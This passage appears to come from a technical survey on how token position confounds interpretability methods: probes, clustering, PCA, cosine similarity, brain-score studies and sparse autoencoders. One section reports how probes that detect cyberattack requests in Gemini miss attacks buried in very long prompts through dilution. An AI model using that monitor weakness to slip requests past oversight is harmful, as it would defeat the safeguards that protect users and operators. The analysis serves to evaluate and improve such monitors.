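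A probe can also score below the baseline and still add information. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) trains probes on sentence embeddings to predict how many propositions a sentence contains. Token count alone had a correlation of 0.810 with the reference count, higher than two of the three probes, but all three probes still had correlations of 0.40 to 0.49 after controlling for length. It is therefore better to compare position alone with position and activations together.

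Features that seem meaningful can also predict a label because they correlate with length. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), counts of words such as "maybe" and "wait" predict whether Qwen3-8B solves a mathematics problem, with an AUROC of 0.807. The AUROC falls to 0.474 after regressing out output length. A baseline that includes output length as a feature would reveal this confound. The length baseline in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses only the prompt's word count. With that single feature, a baseline needs a nonlinear predictor to predict a label that is common only at medium lengths.

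Position isn't always the strongest competing explanation for a probe's performance. In Jeong and colleagues' study of reasoning operations, a baseline using only the words reached an AUROC of 0.85 for Qwen3-8B, much closer to the probe's 0.94 than the position-only baseline was.

**Matched examples.** *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) compares benchmark questions (median length 248 characters) with casual prompts (median length 113 characters). A probe could have separated the two sets by length, so the researchers sorted the prompts into 30 length ranges and took equal numbers from both sets in each range, leaving 1,076 examples per set. The probe still responded to format when they rewrote casual prompts in the style of a benchmark. For probes on pooled activations, the analyst should match token counts, because the BOS term depends on the number of tokens rather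 than characters.

Matching examples by position can discard those that best show the effect of position. When Jeong and colleagues compared stretches of reasoning from similar positions, they excluded any operation with fewer than ten examples in a position range, which left five to seven of the eight operations in each range. The operations most closely tied to one part of the text were the most likely to be excluded, so the matched scores may understate the role of position.

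**Held-out positions.** Training a probe on positions 1 to 50 and testing it on positions 51 to 100 shows whether it learned a rule that works only at the training positions. But if a position signal rises steadily through the text, the probe may rank the new tokens by position just as well as the old ones. A more decisive test uses texts where the relationship between position and label is reversed. In the constructed example of product reviews, this lowered the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.06.

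In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed comparing a probe's score on a real task with its score on a control task, in which each word has a fixed random label. A probe can succeed on the control task only by memorizing words. They called the difference between the two scores selectivity. Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted this idea by giving each position a fixed random label. Averaged over 25 tasks, the control probes reached an AUROC of 0.62 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.60 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they could recognize positions to some extent. On one Qwen task, the real probe scored 0.52 and the control probe 0.55, so the real probe gave no evidence of a learned concept.

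Mehrafarin and Konstas's other control, the shuffling within positions described earlier, measures how much a probe gains from each position's actual success rate. When they applied these control probes to other tasks, the AUROC was only 0.52 in Llama and 0.51 in Qwen, compared with 0.66 and 0.63 for the real probes. So most of what the real probes transferred between tasks was not a shared position pattern.

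Shuffling labels across all examples breaks the link between position and label, so it can't detect a position confound. It does test whether a flexible probe can fit noise. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), an attention probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions with 88% accuracy. With random labels, its accuracy was 28%, so overfitting doesn't explain its success. A linear probe on single tokens reached only 32%, and was slightly better than chance mainly near the end of the text, so the choice of tokens mattered a lot.

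The activations of a model with random weights still carry information about the words in a text and, through the causal mask, about their positions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore compares probes on a trained model with probes on 100 randomly initialized copies, and counts only the improvement over the copies. Sun and Kazakov combined random-weight activations with their position features and got an AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.792 from position alone. The random-weight activations evidently added noise and no useful information.

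A probe on the trained model can outperform probes on randomly initialized copies because of position. Training creates massive activations and may strengthen other position signals, and a random copy would not reproduce these effects. The position-only baseline is therefore necessary even if the probe clearly outperforms those on the random copies.

### Longer texts and later positions

A probe can pass all these controls on short texts and fail on long ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. To make long ones, the researchers added entire code repositories, placing the request before them, after them, or just before the last one. They built harmless prompts in a similar way, with more than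 900,000 tokens on average. These are results for five of their probes:

| Probe | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long texts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
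| Highest-scoring token for each of 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |

Dilution can explain why the averaging probe fails. If 1,000 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt belong to the attack, they supply about a thousandth of the average. The attention probe has the same weakness because its weights must sum to one. If 100 attack tokens each get an attention score 5 higher than every other token, they receive 94% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 1.6% in a 900,000-token one.

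The probe that takes the highest-scoring tokens has the opposite problem, because a long harmless prompt gives it many more chances to raise a false alarm. Averaging within short windows and taking the highest window was a good compromise. It performed nearly as well as the probe trained on long texts, which cost 22 times as much to train.

In these figures, the linear and attention probes miss many long attacks but raise few false alarms. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on short texts, so a general drop in scores on long texts would produce this pattern even if the activations kept the information. The probes might still rank long attacks above long harmless prompts, and an AUROC for long texts would test this.

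Probes can also transfer better from long texts to short ones than the reverse. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained linear probes to recognize invented names, dates and citations in the output of Llama-3.1-8B. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones, regardless of the amount of training data. In the other direction, the gap was below 0.05. Long answers also contain more claims and have a different format, so position may have little to do with the gap. The result still supports including long texts in the training data.

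A probe that relies on length should transfer especially badly. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compares several signals that predict whether a model's answer is correct, including output length and a probe. On a different set of problems, length lost more accuracy than any other signal in six of eight models and practically tied for the largest loss in the other two.

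An analyst can separate the effects of position and dilution by inserting the same passage into filler text. Adding filler after the passage leaves its activations unchanged, because earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, so any change in the score must come from pooling. Moving the passage while keeping the total length fixed changes both its position and the text before it, so repeating this with several kinds of filler helps distinguish the two effects. Kramár and colleagues placed attacks at three points, so reporting missed attacks separately for each would be a good start.

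## Clustering, principal components and similarity scores

An analyst can compare a probe's score with a position-only baseline because the probe has labels, which clustering, principal component analysis and similarity scores lack. These methods describe whatever varies most, and the analyst interprets the result afterwards, usually by reading a few example texts. If a cluster consists of text openings, the examples will share titles and introductions, so the analyst can easily interpret the cluster as semantic.

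### How k-means spends its clusters

k-means minimizes the average squared distance between each token and the mean of its cluster. Suppose a fraction f of tokens are extreme and their mean lies at distance D from the mean of the rest. Giving them their own cluster lowers the average squared distance by f(1 − f)D². If ordinary tokens have norm 1, splitting them can't lower it by more than 1 − f, so the extreme tokens get a cluster first whenever fD² is above 1. With one extreme token per 128-token text and ordinary tokens that average zero, this happens at any norm ratio above √128, or 11.3.

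The constructed example below shows what happens to the other clusters. Half of a collection's 100-token texts are about cooking and half are about football. The first token of every text has the activation (50, 0, 0). For all other tokens, the first coordinate is 0, the second rises evenly from −4 to 4 through the text, and the third is 1 for cooking and −1 for football. An analyst asks for two clusters:

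| Data | Clusters found | Average squared distance left | Distance left by a split on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | First tokens; all others | 6.4 | 30 |
| Without first tokens | Early half; late half | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Without first tokens, centred at each position | Cooking; football | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the first tokens isn't enough, because the remaining activations still vary more with position than with topic. Using more clusters doesn't help much either. With three clusters on all tokens, k-means separates the first tokens from the rest and splits the rest into an early half and a late half. With four, it splits the rest into three consecutive stretches.

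Researchers often choose the number of clusters by silhouette score, which compares a token's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Separating first tokens from all others scores about 0.94 out of a maximum of 1, so this method strongly favors the least informative result.

Real activations do contain topic clusters. When Song and Zhong compared text means in GPT-2 on web text, the average cosine similarity was 0.44 for texts from the same document and 0.10 for texts from different ones. In Llama 2 on Wikipedia text, the figures were 0.60 and 0.47. Extreme delimiters may explain the smaller gap in Llama 2, since they add the same large component to texts on unrelated topics.

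Principal component analysis can split a position signal into components that look like separate concepts. The mean activation at each position follows a few slow cosine waves. Let θ run from 0 at the start of a text to π at the end, and suppose the first two components follow cos θ and cos 2θ. The first orders tokens from early to late, and the second separates the middle of the text from both ends. An analyst might interpret the second as a contrast between an argument and its framing. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. An arch in such a plot is a good reason to color the points by position.

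### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, but a few large coordinates can still dominate it. The cosine between u and v is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured these terms in four older models with 768 coordinates, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then removed the coordinates with the largest terms and calculated how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining coordinates could explain (r²):

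| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | r² without it | r² without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Word2Vec (one fixed vector per word) | 0.13 | 3% | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The r² columns matter more than the averages because a coordinate with the same large value on every token would raise all the cosines but leave their ranking mostly intact. But in BERT, removing one coordinate almost entirely changes which pairs count as similar.

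These coordinates respond strongly to position and punctuation, especially to the first token and to periods. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between two first tokens is above 0.99, compared with 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa for tokens elsewhere. A search for the nearest neighbours of a first token would therefore mostly return other first tokens.

Timkey and van Schijndel also found that zeroing individual coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in the final layer of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. Zeroing the massive activations in Llama-2-7B made the model collapse, but the two results are consistent because the Llama experiment changed an earlier layer, which is followed by many attention blocks.

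To compare corrections, they tested how well cosine similarities between words matched human ratings. Subtracting the overall mean helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still had very high variance. Standardizing each coordinate worked best and improved the match almost everywhere except in BERT's early layers. It also removed an apparent decline in quality towards the last layers, which earlier studies had attributed to specialization for the prediction task.

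The test provides little evidence about smooth position signals, though, because each word's vector was an average over 200 to 500 sentences, which had already removed much of the variation in position. For individual tokens, standardizing over the whole dataset doesn't change how well a linear probe can predict position.

### Compression valleys

Other analysts measure how many directions a layer uses. One such measure is the entropy

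H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j,

where p_j is the share of the total squared norm along the j-th singular direction of the activations. It is zero if all activations lie on one line and largest if they spread evenly over all directions. In many models, it drops in the middle layers and recovers towards the end, a pattern known as a compression valley.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues show that one long vector is enough to produce this pattern. The leading direction is the unit vector v that maximizes Σ_i (x_i · v)², where x_i is the activation of token i. If v points along the first token, the sum is

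M + Σ_i ‖x_i‖² cos²θ_i = M + αR,

where θ_i is the angle between token i and the first token, and the sum runs over the other tokens. The maximum can't be smaller than this. Dividing by the total squared norm, M + R, gives the earlier lower bound on the leading direction's share, p = (c + α)/(c + 1). With n directions and p of at least 1/n, the entropy is then at most

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(n − 1).

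For example, 128 orthogonal activations of equal length have an entropy of 7 bits. If one of them becomes 100 times as long, the entropy drops to 0.18 bits, although the other 127 haven't changed.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause in Llama-3-8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the BOS token. The token's norm then stayed within twice that of other tokens, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Qwen2-7B and Pythia-410M, they had to remove the feed-forward contribution at several layers. Gemma 7B reaches the same state because all its tokens start with large norms and those of the ordinary tokens then shrink, so an analyst has to compare the first token's norm with the others, not just measure its size.

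Low entropy therefore doesn't mean that ordinary tokens have lost information. Across 32 tasks that use activations as text embeddings, performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the models, where the entropy is lowest. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that compression helps with these tasks. Their bound doesn't support this, because it also holds when the ordinary tokens stay spread out. They do stay spread out in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, where PC1 holds only 3% of the variance when the first position is excluded. A better test would recompute the entropy without extreme tokens and check whether it still falls in the layers that perform best.

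The same measurements can influence which layer an analyst chooses. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) uses layer 10 of the genomic model Evo, partly for numerical stability and partly because token norms surge and the representation compresses at layer 11. Recomputing the spectrum at layer 11 without the first token would show whether the activations at other positions also change.

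### Clusters that reveal position

Sometimes position is what the analyst wants to find. Zou, Sun and colleagues studied whether models can report changes to their own activations in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026). Each prompt contained ten labelled tokens. The researchers either added a concept vector to one token's activation or changed nothing, while the text stayed the same. The model had to name the altered token or answer "none". Averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, three models named the right token in 44% to 66% of the altered runs.

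The researchers then ran k-means on the activations at the last token of the prompt. They matched clusters to altered positions on one set of runs and tested the match on another set, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. In each model, accuracy rose sharply between two adjacent layers, the second of which was layer 24 in Qwen3-4B, layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 29 in Gemma-3-12B. In a principal component plot, the ten positions largely overlapped at the first of these layers and formed separate clusters at the second.

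The usual confound, the position of the token whose activations are recorded, can't produce these clusters, because all the activations come from the last token of the prompt. The researchers chose which of the ten tokens to alter.

Interventions also showed that the models use this information. One or two attention heads in the layer where the clusters appear help select the position a model reports. Zou and colleagues ran each model with one position altered, then with a different position altered. Into a third, unaltered run, they inserted those heads' outputs from the first run and the outputs of 32 heads in earlier layers from the second. The models named the position altered in the first run in 38% to 40% of trials and the position altered in the second in 3% to 5%.

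The information may reach the last token before the sudden jump, because k-means finds the positions only once they account for a large part of the variance. A probe might detect them earlier.

### Matching models to brains

Researchers also use similarity scores to compare models with brains. They fit a regression that predicts brain activity from a model's activations for the same text, and call its accuracy on held-out data a brain score. A 2021 study found high scores for GPT-2 XL and suggested that the brain may also work by predicting the next word. Untrained models also scored surprisingly well, which some researchers took as a sign that the transformer architecture itself is brain-like.

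Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalyzed that study's data. In its main dataset, participants read passages of three or four sentences, with one brain scan per sentence. Feghhi and colleagues calculated how much of the brain activity explained by GPT-2 XL simple features could also explain:

1 − (R² of features and model together − R² of features alone) / R² of model alone

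A sentence's position in the passage and its word count accounted for 98% and 100% in the two experiments for the untrained model, and 39% and 61% for the trained model. Adding static word embeddings raised the trained model's figures to 81% and 90%.

The researchers pooled each sentence by summing the activations of all its tokens, which explains how an untrained model can encode sentence length. The first feed-forward block gives every token a component with a positive average, so the sum grows with the number of tokens. The information about sentence position comes from GPT-2's position vectors, which differ between positions even when they are random.

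In a second dataset, of brain activity recorded with electrodes while people read eight-word sentences, word position alone accounted for 82% of what the trained model explained.

The data split also inflated the scores. The 2021 study assigned sentences to training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could be in both. Under this split, features that only made neighbouring sentences in a passage similar, and contained no information about language, outperformed GPT-2 XL on the main dataset.

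*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to more models. Splitting the data by whole passages instead of at random nearly reversed the ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers on the main dataset (the correlations between the two rankings were −0.60 to −0.86). Position and word rate accounted for over 98% of the untrained model's match to the brain data on all three datasets. For the trained model, they accounted for over 80% on two datasets and, when combined with context-free word vectors, over 85% on the main one.

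These results make the scores weak evidence of shared language processing, but they don't show that the match is meaningless. Hadidi and colleagues point out that position may be a proxy for linguistic content. In the electrode data, for example, activity at many sites rises through a sentence as readers build up its meaning. Their conclusions also cover only these three datasets. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports a match in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, but likewise describes it as weak evidence of shared computation.

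### Checking clusters and components

Before reading any examples, the analyst should tabulate cluster membership by token index and by relative position in the text. For principal components, the analyst should plot each component's average value at every position. If position alone predicts most tokens' clusters, any semantic label needs separate evidence.

The next step is to repeat the analysis without extreme tokens, and then again after per-position centring. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two clusterings of the same tokens agree. It is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the constructed example, the clusters found before and after centring have an index of about 0, so the original clusters did not reflect topic. A lower index alone doesn't prove that a cluster was spurious, because centring also removes part of any topic that tends to occur at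 particular positions.

Getting the same clusters from several random starts is weak evidence that they reflect content, since tokens with extreme activations will form a cluster almost every time. A more useful test is to place neutral filler of varying length before each text. A cluster based on token index will then contain different parts of the text, while a cluster based on content should keep mostly the same passages.

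Finally, the analyst can run the same texts through an untrained copy of the model. Delisle and Tan found no dominant PC1 in the untrained copies of Pythia-160M they tested. But untrained GPT-2 XL encoded sentence position and length, so the lack of a dominant PC1 doesn't rule out a position signal. The analyst should therefore repeat the full clustering on the untrained copy. Clusters that also appear there don't depend on anything the model learned.

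## Training and evaluating sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also learn without labels. Analysts usually judge them by how closely they reconstruct activations and by how much the model's predictions depend on each learned direction. Tokens with extreme activations distort both measures. An SAE can also split a smooth position signal among several features that look like separate concepts.

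### Splitting the reconstruction error

An SAE turns an activation x into a long list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from them:

z = TopK(ReLU(W(x − b) + c))

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here W, b, c and the unit-length directions d_j are learned. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. Analysts call a direction and its coefficient a feature. A feature is active on a token if its coefficient isn't zero. Training minimizes the average of ‖x − x̂‖².

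The usual score is the unexplained variance reported earlier, also called the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − μ‖²

where μ is the average activation.

Delisle and Tan split this score into a part along PC1 and a part for everything else. Let E₁ and V₁ be the average squared error and the variance along PC1, and let E₂ and V₂ be the same quantities summed over all other directions. These directions are perpendicular to PC1, so the errors and the variances both add up:

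FVU_total = (E₁ + E₂) / (V₁ + V₂)

= V₁/(V₁ + V₂) · E₁/V₁ + V₂/(V₁ + V₂) · E₂/V₂

= w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

Here w₁ is the PC1 share. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, the error along PC1 was less than 0.3% of the total error. The first term is therefore close to zero, and content FVU is approximately FVU_total / (1 − w₁).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for 99.888% of the variance, and the other directions account for 0.112%. The SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance. Nearly all of the 0.037% it leaves unexplained lies outside PC1, where it makes up 33% of the variance.

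| Model | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.9% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAE has the lowest total FVU in the table but the highest content FVU. Content FVU covers everything outside PC1, which includes smooth position directions as well as content.

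Content FVU is also easier to compare across text lengths. The published Pythia-160M SAE whose total FVU was five times as high on long texts as on short ones has a content FVU of 0.18 on the long texts and 0.19 on the short ones.

An analyst could instead score only ordinary tokens, but should then measure variance from those tokens' own mean. On ordinary tokens in GPT-2, Delisle and Tan report a total FVU of 0.094 and a content FVU of 0.136. The two values would be much closer if PC1 mattered little among ordinary tokens. The gap probably arises because they measure variance from the mean of all tokens, which extreme tokens pull along PC1. Every ordinary token then appears to have a large component along PC1, which the SAE can reconstruct easily.

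### Many ways to rebuild one direction

PC1 is a single direction, so an SAE could represent it with one feature pointing each way. Delisle and Tan prove that it can also do so in infinitely many other ways without any error. Let v be the PC1 direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, and take two features

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

To reconstruct an activation of size a along v, the SAE gives each feature the coefficient a/(2 cos θ). The two components along u cancel, and the components along v add up to a. This works for any u and any angle θ between 0° and 90°. The training objective only counts active features and doesn't limit the size of their coefficients, so it doesn't favor any of these solutions as long as enough features are available. The random starting weights can therefore determine which solution training finds.

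The same cancellation can make these features look important. Analysts often measure a feature's importance by setting its coefficient to zero and recording how much the model's loss rises. Suppose a is 100 and θ is 80°. Each coefficient is then 288. Each feature contributes 50 along PC1, and their contributions along u are 284 and −284, which cancel. Removing one feature leaves an error of 50 along PC1 and 284 along u, while removing both leaves an error of only 100, all along PC1. The single feature looks crucial because removing it introduces a large component along u that the original activation did not have.

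To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important feature that lies outside PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. But when they removed Qwen's 50 most important features together, the components along PC1 mattered more. Removing the whole features raised the loss by 5.7, removing only their components along PC1 raised it by 4.4, and removing only the components outside PC1 raised it by 2.0. Removing one feature mainly breaks a cancellation, while removing many also deletes the extreme activation that the model depends on.

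### How often important features recur

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten models, usually using five random seeds per model. Each SAE had four times as many features as the activation has coordinates, with 64 features active per token. They trained the SAEs on middle-layer activations from 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature from another run.

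In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features chosen at random. Most of the unmatched features near the top of the ranking were moderately aligned with PC1. Delisle and Tan measure this alignment by the squared cosine between the feature and PC1. Each SAE had between 38 and 106 moderately aligned features, about 1% of those in use, and at most 2.6% of them recurred.

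The threshold of 0.7 helps explain this low rate. If two features each have an alignment of 0.2, their components along PC1 contribute only 0.2 to their cosine. The other 0.5 would have to come from directions outside PC1, which can differ from run to run. A feature that lies almost entirely along PC1 can reach the threshold through its PC1 component alone, and the few such features recurred in every run.

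In some models, the problem is closely tied to the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features that reconstruct PC1 are active almost exclusively on the BOS token. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with ten runs, excluding the first position from the importance calculation raised sharing among the top 50 from 5.5% to 70% without changing the SAEs. This correction is unlikely to be enough in Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 remains dominant even without the first position.

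Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and compared stable features, which recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, with unstable features, which recurred in at most 5%. Removing random stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions more than removing four times as many random unstable ones. They chose this ratio because unstable features are active less often.

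Both results can be true because Gerasimov and colleagues measured typical unstable features, whereas the features that rebuild PC1 are a small group at the top of the importance ranking. Delisle and Tan also found that, across all features, more important ones recur slightly more often, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs span similar subspaces, even though the individual directions differ. If a feature doesn't recur in a second SAE, that SAE may therefore have divided the same part of the activation space differently.

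### A penalty on large coefficients

Adding β(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m) to the training loss favors reconstructions of PC1 whose coefficients have a smaller sum. In the two-feature example, the coefficients sum to a/cos θ, which is smallest when θ is zero and both features lie along PC1, and twice as large at 60°.

In GPT-2, a penalty with β = 0.3 raised sharing among the top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active features fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and content FVU from 0.1394 to 0.1387. SAEs that use ReLU with this kind of penalty instead of TopK had sharing rates of 95% to 100% in all eight models tested.

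With the penalty, the number of features partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300 per run, and these features still made up 73% of the top 50. But 72% of them now recurred, compared with 3% before. The penalty therefore made the division of PC1 among features more reproducible, but not simply by replacing them with one feature along PC1.

The right penalty depends on the training set-up. In another GPT-2 experiment by Delisle and Tan, the same β left almost no active features. In Pythia-1.4B, a penalty of 10 gave 98% sharing but left only about eight features active per token and raised content FVU from 0.23 to 0.54. High sharing alone is therefore not evidence of a good SAE.

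Delisle and Tan also tried starting training with one feature along PC1. In GPT-2, this raised sharing among the top 50 from 5.5% to 68%, but worsened content FVU from 0.149 to 0.165.

### Bypass and the post-hoc filter

The repair that Delisle and Tan recommend, called bypass, keeps PC1 out of the SAE. It has three steps:

1. Find the PC1 direction v and the mean μ of the training activations.
2. Train the SAE on x − μ − (v · (x − μ))v, which has no component along PC1.
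3. When using the SAE, add the removed PC1 component and the mean back to its output.

The model still gets the exact extreme activation it depends on, while the SAE's features only have to represent the rest.

A cheaper option, which requires no training, is to leave features out of the importance ranking if their squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This filter removes 0.7% to 3.9% of the features in use. The table shows how many features recur with each method:

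| Model | All features, standard | All features, bypass | Top 50, standard | Top 50, filter | Top 50, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 44.3% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0% | 46.5% | 13.0% | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 58.7% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 61.1% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 68.0% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
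| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 61.4% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 62.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 60.6% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

In the models where important features recurred less often than others, bypass raised sharing among the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The Gemma models had little room for improvement. Sharing across the whole dictionary changed little, except in Qwen, so neither method solves the general problem that SAE features differ between runs.

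Bypass also improves reconstruction, whereas the filter does not change the SAE. Bypass reduced content FVU by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. Replacing Qwen's activations with the SAE's output raised the model's loss by 0.115 with the standard SAE and by 0.065 with bypass. In the other eight models tested, bypass reduced this increase in loss by 0.6% to 11%.

Part of the improvement comes from freeing features that standard SAEs use to represent PC1. On tokens with extreme norms, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen use about 63 of their 64 active features this way. On ordinary tokens, the number is about 3 for GPT-2, 1 for Pythia and 27 for Qwen, which helps explain why Qwen gains so much more.

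Bypass uses one extra number per token, the PC1 coefficient. When Delisle and Tan reduced the number of active features to 63 to compensate, Qwen kept 99% of its improvement in content FVU and three other models kept 68% to 80%.

Features that recur aren't necessarily useful, so Delisle and Tan also tested whether the top features could control a model's grammar. They selected five of the top 50 features and copied their values from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse. An edit counted as successful if it switched the model's preference between "is" and "are" and a similar edit based on a noun that wasn't the subject did not.

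| Model | Standard top 50 | With filter | With bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9% | 7% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 32% | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65% | 65% | 64% |

The filter does about as well as bypass here, so an analyst who already has an SAE and only wants a better list of important features has little reason to retrain it.

### Where the correction makes little difference

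Bypass hardly affects probes trained on SAE features. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion on the 20 most informative features of each SAE. Accuracy, averaged over four datasets, changed by less than one percentage point in every model. These classifiers can give little weight to the features that reconstruct PC1. Probes on the original activations did equally well with and without PC1, so PC1 wasn't interfering with these tasks.

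Bypass had mixed effects on how well a language model could describe the top features. One model wrote a description of each feature, and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active. The AUROC of these predictions rose from 0.55 to 0.73 for Pythia-1.4B but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B. Many of Llama's original top features are active only on the BOS token, which may make them unusually easy to describe. A high AUROC can therefore reflect position rather than meaning.

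The low sharing rates also depend partly on setting features to zero. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each active coefficient with another positive value of the same feature, sharing among the top 50 in GPT-2 was 83% without bypass and 85% with it. In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, sharing was still only 28% and 52% without bypass, compared with 96% and 98% with it. An analyst who ranks features should therefore try more than one kind of replacement before concluding that PC1 is the cause.

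Bypass is also unnecessary where PC1 doesn't dominate. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the PC1 share is only 11%, and 96% of the top features recur without correction. The recurrence rates were 8% and 14% in two other layers, which had PC1 shares of 93% and 94%.

### Preprocessing before training

The simplest preprocessing divides all activations by one number, as the Gemma Scope SAEs do. This makes it easier to use the same training settings at different layers, but leaves both the FVU and the PC1 share unchanged. Total and content FVU are nevertheless close in most Gemma Scope SAEs, probably because their training and evaluation leave out the BOS token. The exceptions are in the middle layers. Content FVU is 1.25 times total FVU at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 1.56 times at layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, which implies PC1 shares of about 20% and 36% even without BOS.

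OpenAI's SAEs rescale each token's activation separately, subtracting the mean of its coordinates and then scaling it to unit norm (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). Delisle and Tan report that for one of the GPT-2 SAEs OpenAI released, content FVU is 1.03 times total FVU on the rescaled activations and 10.9 times on the original ones. The rescaling therefore changes what total FVU measures as well as how the SAE trains.

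Delisle and Tan compared this recipe with whitening and with bypass on four models. They undid the preprocessing before measuring errors. Each cell gives content FVU first and then the model's loss when the SAE's output replaces its activations:

| Model | Standard | Bypass (63 features) | Unit norm per token | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.137; 4.114 | 0.134; 4.116 | 0.138; 4.129 | 0.134; 4.136 |
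| Pythia-1.4B | 0.221; 3.196 | 0.219; 3.184 | 0.222; 3.201 | 0.218; 3.202 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.323; 2.505 | 0.202; 2.465 | 0.474; 2.656 | 0.196; 2.465 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.198; 3.042 | 0.195; 3.036 | 0.195; 3.038 | 0.200; 3.041 |

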